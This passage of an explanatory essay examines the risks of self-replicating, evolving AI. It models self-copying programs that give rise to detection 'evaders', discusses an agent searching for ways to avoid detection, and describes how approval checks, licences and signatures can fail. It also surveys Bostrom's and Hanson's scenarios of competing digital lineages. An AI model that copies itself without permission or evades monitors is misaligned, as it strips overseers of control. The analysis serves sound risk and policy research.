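Parasites spread more slowly when hosts become scarce, as in Tierra, rather than out of restraint, and they can do great damage before that point. Boudry himself notes one exception to his rule, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction. He thinks feral AI would face better-matched opponents.

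#### Precaution and timing

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

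Boudry answers that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. He blames the principle for deaths from air pollution in countries that gave up nuclear power, and for the suspension of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he accepts a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

The reply's rule about the worst outcome goes further than the Rio text, whose phrase "cost-effective measures" requires some weighing of costs. The difference matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support and which would burden few people, but it matters a good deal for restrictions on open-weight models, because those models have many ordinary uses.

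The original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where Covid-19 first appeared. Boudry pointed out that the virus's lineage had long been evolving in wild animals, while AI has always been under human control. The reply says the comparison was about ignoring a known danger. It also cites studies of self-replication, including Palisade's, as evidence that the transition is already possible, but those studies tested whether models can copy themselves, not whether the copies evolve.

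### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Boudry fully accepts Müller and colleagues' claim that, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it, any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, unless the control is perfect. In the same way, antibiotics that kill most bacteria favour the resistant ones.

An invented example can test how much follows from this. Suppose a million copies of an AI program are running on computers whose owners know nothing about them. In each generation, every program makes 50 new copies and then stops. Security teams find and delete 99 per cent of the new copies, so each program leaves half a successor on average, and the population halves every generation. It dies out after about 20 generations. In that time the programs make

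$$50{,}000{,}000 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) \approx 100{,}000{,}000$$

copies. If one copying in ten million produces an evader, a variant that the security teams can't find, about ten evaders should appear before the population is gone. The chance that none appears is about 1 in 22,000.

Now suppose the security teams start when only 100 copies exist. The programs make about 10,000 further copies before they die out, and the expected number of evaders is 0.001. The same defence now fails in about one in a thousand outbreaks instead of almost every time.

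Deleting a larger share of the copies makes much less difference:

| Share of new copies deleted | Expected evaders, starting from a million copies | Expected evaders, starting from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 20 | 0.002 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.001 |
| 99.9% | 5.3 | 0.0005 |

A million programs make 50 million copies in the first generation alone, so about five evaders appear no matter how thoroughly the teams delete the rest. If the teams delete less than 98 per cent of the copies, each program leaves more than one successor, and the population grows even without evaders.

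The claim about selection is correct in that stricter control favours escape more strongly. At a deletion rate of 99 per cent, an evader leaves 100 times as many surviving copies as an ordinary program, and at 99.9 per cent it leaves 1,000 times as many. But stricter control also leaves fewer chances for an evader to arise through copying, so imperfect control can succeed if it starts early enough. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, although it is still the only human disease they have eradicated.

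#### What the example assumes about evaders

The example treats evaders as completely safe from deletion. Suppose instead that the security teams still delete 97 per cent of them. A new evader then has a 3 per cent chance of surviving its first generation. If it survives, it leaves 1.5 surviving copies on average, and its line has about a 59 per cent chance of establishing itself. Starting from a million programs, the expected number of lasting evader lines falls from ten to about 0.18.

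In the example, a program also needs only a single change to evade detection, and that change has no downside for it. If evasion took two separate changes and the first was useless alone, evaders would be far rarer. The security teams in the example never learn from the evaders they find, though real defenders would study them and update their methods.

The most doubtful assumption is that evaders arise by chance, independently of one another. A capable agent might look for a way to avoid detection, and if one copy can find it, many identical copies probably can too. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a further possibility, raised by Müller and colleagues, that a language model might work out what it needs and find the code for it, much as bacteria can take resistance genes from unrelated lineages. The figure of one in ten million could then be much too low, and even an outbreak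 of 100 copies could produce an evader. Early control would still give the agents less time to search, but the number of copies would no longer be a good measure of the risk.

### Controls on copying

*Evolvable AI* calls for people to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and says that this control must be absolute and complete. By the reasoning above, imperfect control is still worth having, at least against evaders that arise by chance, as long as it keeps the number of unsupervised copies small.

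Central control is easiest to picture for robots, because their bodies have to be built somewhere. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving robots, warns that these machines could be dangerous without being as intelligent as people. Animal-level intelligence in a strong body might be enough, and large numbers of simple robots could cooperate as ants and wasps do. If only one factory can build the robots, its owners can stop their reproduction by closing it. That safeguard would be lost if robots could build one another from scrap.

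Software can be copied without a factory, but a company that keeps its model's weights secret still has something close to central control, because every authorised copy runs on machines that the company owns or rents. It loses that control if somebody steals the weights or if an agent starts unauthorised copies inside the company. The developer of an open-weight model gives up control when it publishes the weights, because it can't recall the files. Governments could still supervise the large data centres where the most capable models run, but this would become less effective if smaller models became able to replicate on household devices.

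Central control also has a drawback, as Boudry's argument about many breeders shows. If a single authority chose the wrong criterion, its mistake would spread to every copy, and there would be no differently bred systems to compare them with.

#### Approval before copying

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues suggest more specific measures. Agents would need a person's approval before deploying themselves or setting up their own hosting. Reviewers would check the origin of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and of merges, which combine the weights of several models. Routine tests would put deceptive agents at a disadvantage. They also propose licences, staged releases and audits.

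Requiring approval before copying gives evaders fewer chances to arise than deleting copies afterwards. If each of the million programs again attempts 50 copies, and a barrier stops 99 per cent of the attempts before a copy exists, the population still halves in every generation. But the programs make only about a million copies in all, compared with 100 million under deletion, so the expected number of evaders falls from ten to 0.1. This assumes that variants arise only through copying. An agent that can rewrite itself while it runs could become an evader without making any copies.

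A human approver may not stop 99 per cent of harmful attempts, because somebody who has to approve thousands of routine requests a day will soon stop reading them closely. Hendrycks also expects companies to drop such checks after months in which they find nothing. A licence binds only those who apply for one. Licensing could still make accidental releases rarer and limit how many copies exist when one occurs.

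#### Thresholds

Regulators need some way to decide which systems require these controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without something to measure. They propose assessing five properties:

1. Can the system replicate or start new instances by itself?
2. Do its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist in a form that later copies inherit?
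3. Can it produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself?
4. Does anything favour some variants over others, such as test scores, market success or survival?
5. Does it have access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other means of acting?

Developers of powerful agents would also keep records of where each prompt, memory and set of weights came from. They could not release a system that rents cloud computers or deploys itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.

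The questions suit the problem better than a general test of intelligence, because a modest program that copies itself may be more dangerous in this respect than a brilliant one that can't. But many ordinary agents already have four of the five properties. They save memories, rewrite their instructions, receive ratings from users and browse the web. Only the ability to replicate without permission separates them from a population that could evolve on its own, so a regulator who simply counted properties would flag many harmless systems.

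Rana and Singh also set no numerical limits, despite asking for measurable thresholds. Most of their conditions are prohibitions that a system either obeys or breaks. One useful measure would be the average number of further copies each copy makes before it stops or somebody removes it. This number has to stay below one for the population to shrink. Researchers could estimate it in a closed network with realistic defences and require it to be well below one, since better models or cheaper hardware could raise it quickly. They could also test whether differences between copies pass to the next generation and affect this number.

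The records would help investigators trace a fault, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did for the missing markers. Signatures would let a computer's owner refuse to run an unapproved variant. Both work only if whoever runs the machine cooperates. An agent that has taken over somebody's television box can run an unsigned copy there without recording it.

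## Competition among digital populations over the long run

Controls on copying protect a creator's goal only where somebody enforces them. Over the long run, many digital lineages might compete under different owners, or with no owner at all. A lineage that spends resources on its creator's goal could then lose ground to one that doesn't, as type B lost to type A. Most of the arguments about where this would lead are older than today's language models, and some cover people as well as programs, in the expectation that human minds will become software too.

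### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that evolution's record of producing minds, language and culture is poor evidence that it will go on producing things worth having. However rarely life evolves intelligence, intelligent observers will always find that it did so on their own planet. And even if past progress was no accident, it might stop.

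His first scenario begins with uploads, which are software copies of human minds made by scanning brains in fine detail. It then unfolds in steps:

1. An upload finds that hiring a specialised module to do its arithmetic is cheaper than doing the work itself.
2. It does the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its own life.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread.
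4. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking earn less and slowly lose ground.

Whole minds may eventually disappear, leaving only modules that trade with one another. Their economy could be far richer and more intricate than ours, but if no part of it is conscious, there would be "nobody there to benefit from it". Something like a human mind might remain the most efficient combination if modules have to fit together very closely, but Bostrom sees no compelling reason to count on this.

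In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, art, play and friendship. A taste for these things helped our ancestors leave descendants, but nothing guarantees that it will keep doing so. Bostrom doubts that wit and play would survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, because software that copies itself has no mate to impress and an auditor could inspect its abilities directly. Some extravagant displays are not worth having anyway, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their wealth in public.

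People escape much of this pressure today because few try to have as many children as possible, and because children take years to grow up. An upload could copy itself at once, as an adult, and its population might double in days. No economy could keep up for long. Even if people settled space in all directions at the speed of light, they would gain resources at a rate that grew only with the square of time, while unlimited copying would increase the population exponentially. Average income would fall towards the cost of staying in operation, and an upload that spent anything on play would have less left for copying.

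A small difference in thrift is enough. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its output on things it values and grows by 9 per cent. After $t$ years the second lineage's share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{st}}$$

where $s$ is the difference between the logarithms of the two yearly growth factors, here about 0.009. After 500 years the share has fallen from a half to about 1 per cent.

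The second lineage would still be much richer than when it started, if growth could last that long. Bostrom distinguishes such a falling share from extinction, in which rivals take everything a lineage has. He counts both as disasters because the rivals use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

### Changing what pays

One remedy would be to stop ruthless variants from arising. Error correction can prevent random mutations, but an agent's character may also change when it learns something, gains a new ability or combines with other modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to multiply, so the original population already contains such variants.

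Bostrom therefore prefers to change which lineages spread. Banning outsourcing would reduce output, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to work. Taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds of mind people value would limit outsourcing to the tasks where it brings the greatest returns. In the example, a 10 per cent tax on the output of the lineage that reinvests everything would cut its growth to 9 per cent, and the other lineage would stop falling behind.

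People who value such minds could also pay for them, but Bostrom gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Richer competitors might rob these people or turn the law against them. Some of their descendants may want other things. And if everybody would like such minds to exist in the distant future, each person can leave the others to pay.

The tax has to apply everywhere. If one country levied it and spent the proceeds on its citizens' pleasures, that country would grow at 9 per cent while its neighbours grew at 10, and selection among countries would replace selection among individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. The singleton might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

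The conclusion follows if the things people value slow a lineage's growth and growth alone determines which lineages prevail. Bostrom does not claim to know that this is our default future. He also admits that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### A race between the stars

Coordination is hardest over interstellar distances. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who spread between "oases" such as stars. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. The colonies differ in what they want, nobody controls them all, and nothing travels faster than light.

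Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other oases. Let $R$ be the resources it can spend on seeds, $C$ the cost of one seed, and $A$ the number of seeds that have to set off for one to survive the journey. If the oases ahead are empty, the colony founds on average

$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

new colonies. If each hop covers a distance $x$ and takes a time $T$, including the wait before launch, the lineage advances at speed $x/T$. Hanson shows that the lineages at the leading edge will be those with the highest $x/T$ that still keep $G$ at 1 or more.

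$G$ ends up at exactly 1. Suppose each colony at the front founded two others. A colony that launched slightly earlier, with fewer resources, might found only 1.5 on average, but its descendants would get ahead and take the next oases. Selection for earlier launches can continue until each colony founds one successor on average, even if it launches a million seeds.

Such a race leaves little time for anything but expansion. Suppose oases are ten light years apart, a flight takes 20 years, and a colony needs 80 years to prepare its seeds. A lineage that spends no time on anything else covers 1,200 light years in 12,000 years. A rival that spends another 20 years at every stop on something its founders valued covers only 1,000, and every oasis further out is already taken.

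Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. But his model leaves out several things, including property rights, coordination between colonies, and slower waves of colonists who want something different.

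In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) treats coordination as decisive. If a strong central government held all colonists to the same standard personality for a million years, and that personality preferred slow expansion, expansion would be slow. The critical period begins when interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced latecomers can overrun colonists who defy central control. Once that growth slows, nobody can catch colonists who have already left at high speed. Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

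### Competing first and spending later

The losing lineages in these examples spend on their goals while they are still competing. Carl Shulman, among others, has pointed out that an agent with a long-term goal can do better by competing as hard as anyone while there is still something to win, then spending its winnings on the goal. In the first example, a patient lineage would reinvest everything for 500 years, keep its half of the wealth, and only then start to spend. Until then it would behave just like a lineage that valued only growth, so selection could not favour one over the other.

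Carrying the goal need not be much of a disadvantage either. A space probe must already carry star maps, designs and programs, and a description of its final purpose would add very little. If the addition slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years, which is less than the difference ordinary luck would make. In the formula above, the goal is safe as long as $st$ stays small. If the difference in growth were 0.00001 a year instead of 0.009, the lineage would still hold 49.9 per cent after 500 years.

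Hanson's later essay gives this argument some support. Competition at the front selects only weakly against colonists who leave a few members behind to settle. A developed oasis can defend itself with few resources, so those settlers determine what the region is like for a long time afterwards. Hanson calls their preferences somewhat arbitrary because that competition has hardly shaped them.

The argument depends on several conditions, however:

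- The agent must represent its goal and be able to plan, unlike Tierra's programs.
- The goal must lose little by waiting, and must not rule out the methods that win. An agent that wants to relieve suffering now cannot wait 500 years. One that refuses to steal, or to work conscious copies to exhaustion, will be at a disadvantage throughout the race if those things pay.
- The agent's descendants must still have the goal when the time comes to spend, and must act on it.
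- The race must end. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the race for new territory, but rivalry between settled neighbours could go on indefinitely.
- Defence must be cheaper than attack. Otherwise the winners have to keep spending on weapons.
- Agents with the goal must hold a large share at the start, because patience preserves their share without increasing it.

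The problem of forbidden methods seems the hardest to overcome. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith discussed whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. According to a summary, he argues that they may when competing with "locust-like" values, which pursue growth and power for their own sake, even if people have learned to make AI systems do what they intend. One commenter guesses that taking no precautions against such values would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation, but thinks serious measures would be needed if attackers in space had an advantage over defenders.

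Waiting out the competition would also be risky in Bostrom's first scenario. An upload could outsource everything, perhaps even its consciousness, and plan to restore itself afterward. The plan would work only if some module still stored it, had the power to carry it out, and had not been replaced by a more efficient module that lacked it.

### When humans are part of what reproduces

The competitors could merge. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as part of a cell. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI could become parts of one reproducing unit in a similar way.

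An experiment with bacteria shows that rules imposed from outside can start such a process. Two strains, one with a red marker and one with a green, grew together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the researchers kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance, which looked yellow, and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds these mixtures were still yellow. Where the researchers had chosen mixtures at random, green had taken over completely, because green cells grow faster. Selection among mixtures had overridden selection among cells, even though neither strain had evolved to live with the other.

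Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Pairs of person and AI would then differ, have offspring and pass on their joint characteristics. The AI would not have to copy itself, since people would copy it. Rainey expects selection to make the partners increasingly dependent on each other, until they no longer need the law.

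Rainey's own comparison with gut microbes shows a weakness in this version. He says people and their microbes would evolve as a unit if mothers passed the microbes on at birth and no others arrived later. But people install new software throughout their lives, and an AI system inherited in childhood would probably be obsolete before its owner had children.

Companies might avoid this problem. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) suggests that a business could store its routines, training and decision procedures in an AI system and copy that system into new businesses, which would then recruit their own staff. The market would favour the types of business that produce the most successful copies. These businesses would probably hire and keep people based on how well they follow the system's decisions. They could reproduce much faster than families and could control what software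 they run.

The creators' goals are harder to identify once the creators belong to the unit that reproduces. They could be the goals of the people who first adopted the AI or of those who live with it generations later. The two may diverge, because anyone who grows up with an inherited AI will partly learn from it what to want. Selection would favour pairs in which the person is content with whatever helps the pair reproduce, so later generations' satisfaction would be weak evidence that the original goals had survived. A more informative test would be whether people could still reject the AI and raise children without it. Rainey also fears that states or religious groups might tamper with what parents pass on. The goals that spread would then be those of the state or group that tampered.

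Starting the partnership doesn't guarantee control of it either. When the ancestors of our cells formed, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell, while the other became the mitochondria and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of something they started.

### Whether a changed descendant is a failure

A program that fills the disk it was meant to clear has failed by its engineer's standard. That failure does not settle whether a descendant with different goals could have a good life, or whether it would be good to create one.

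The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and was willing for them to inherit the future as natural children do. On this view, a change in the machines' goals is no more a failure than a daughter's decision not to take over the family firm. The comparison assumes that the machines would have experiences, which is in doubt. Parents can usually see that their daughter cares about something and enjoys her life, but selection for copying does not ensure that digital descendants will do either.

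Hanson is more detached. In *Earth a status report* he accepts that "evolution will continue to change my descendants, including as needed their values". He writes that the frontier colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives, though he declines to praise or condemn that future. His attitude has some historical support, since few of us would want our distant ancestors to have fixed our values. But "as needed" sets no limit. If any change is acceptable as long as it helps descendants compete, only their success at competing has to last. As Bostrom points out, if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would have to call the outcome good.

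Bostrom does not object to minds made of silicon, and he could accept a strange form of life if it were conscious and its welfare mattered. One reply to his second scenario is that selection might produce workers who love what we would call drudgery. The first scenario, in which nobody is left to benefit, faces a deeper difficulty because we do not know which systems are conscious. If any sufficiently intelligent way of processing information produces consciousness, the scenario cannot happen. If not, a singleton that wanted to subsidise conscious minds would need a test to identify them, and the subsidy would favour every lineage that passed the test, conscious or not.
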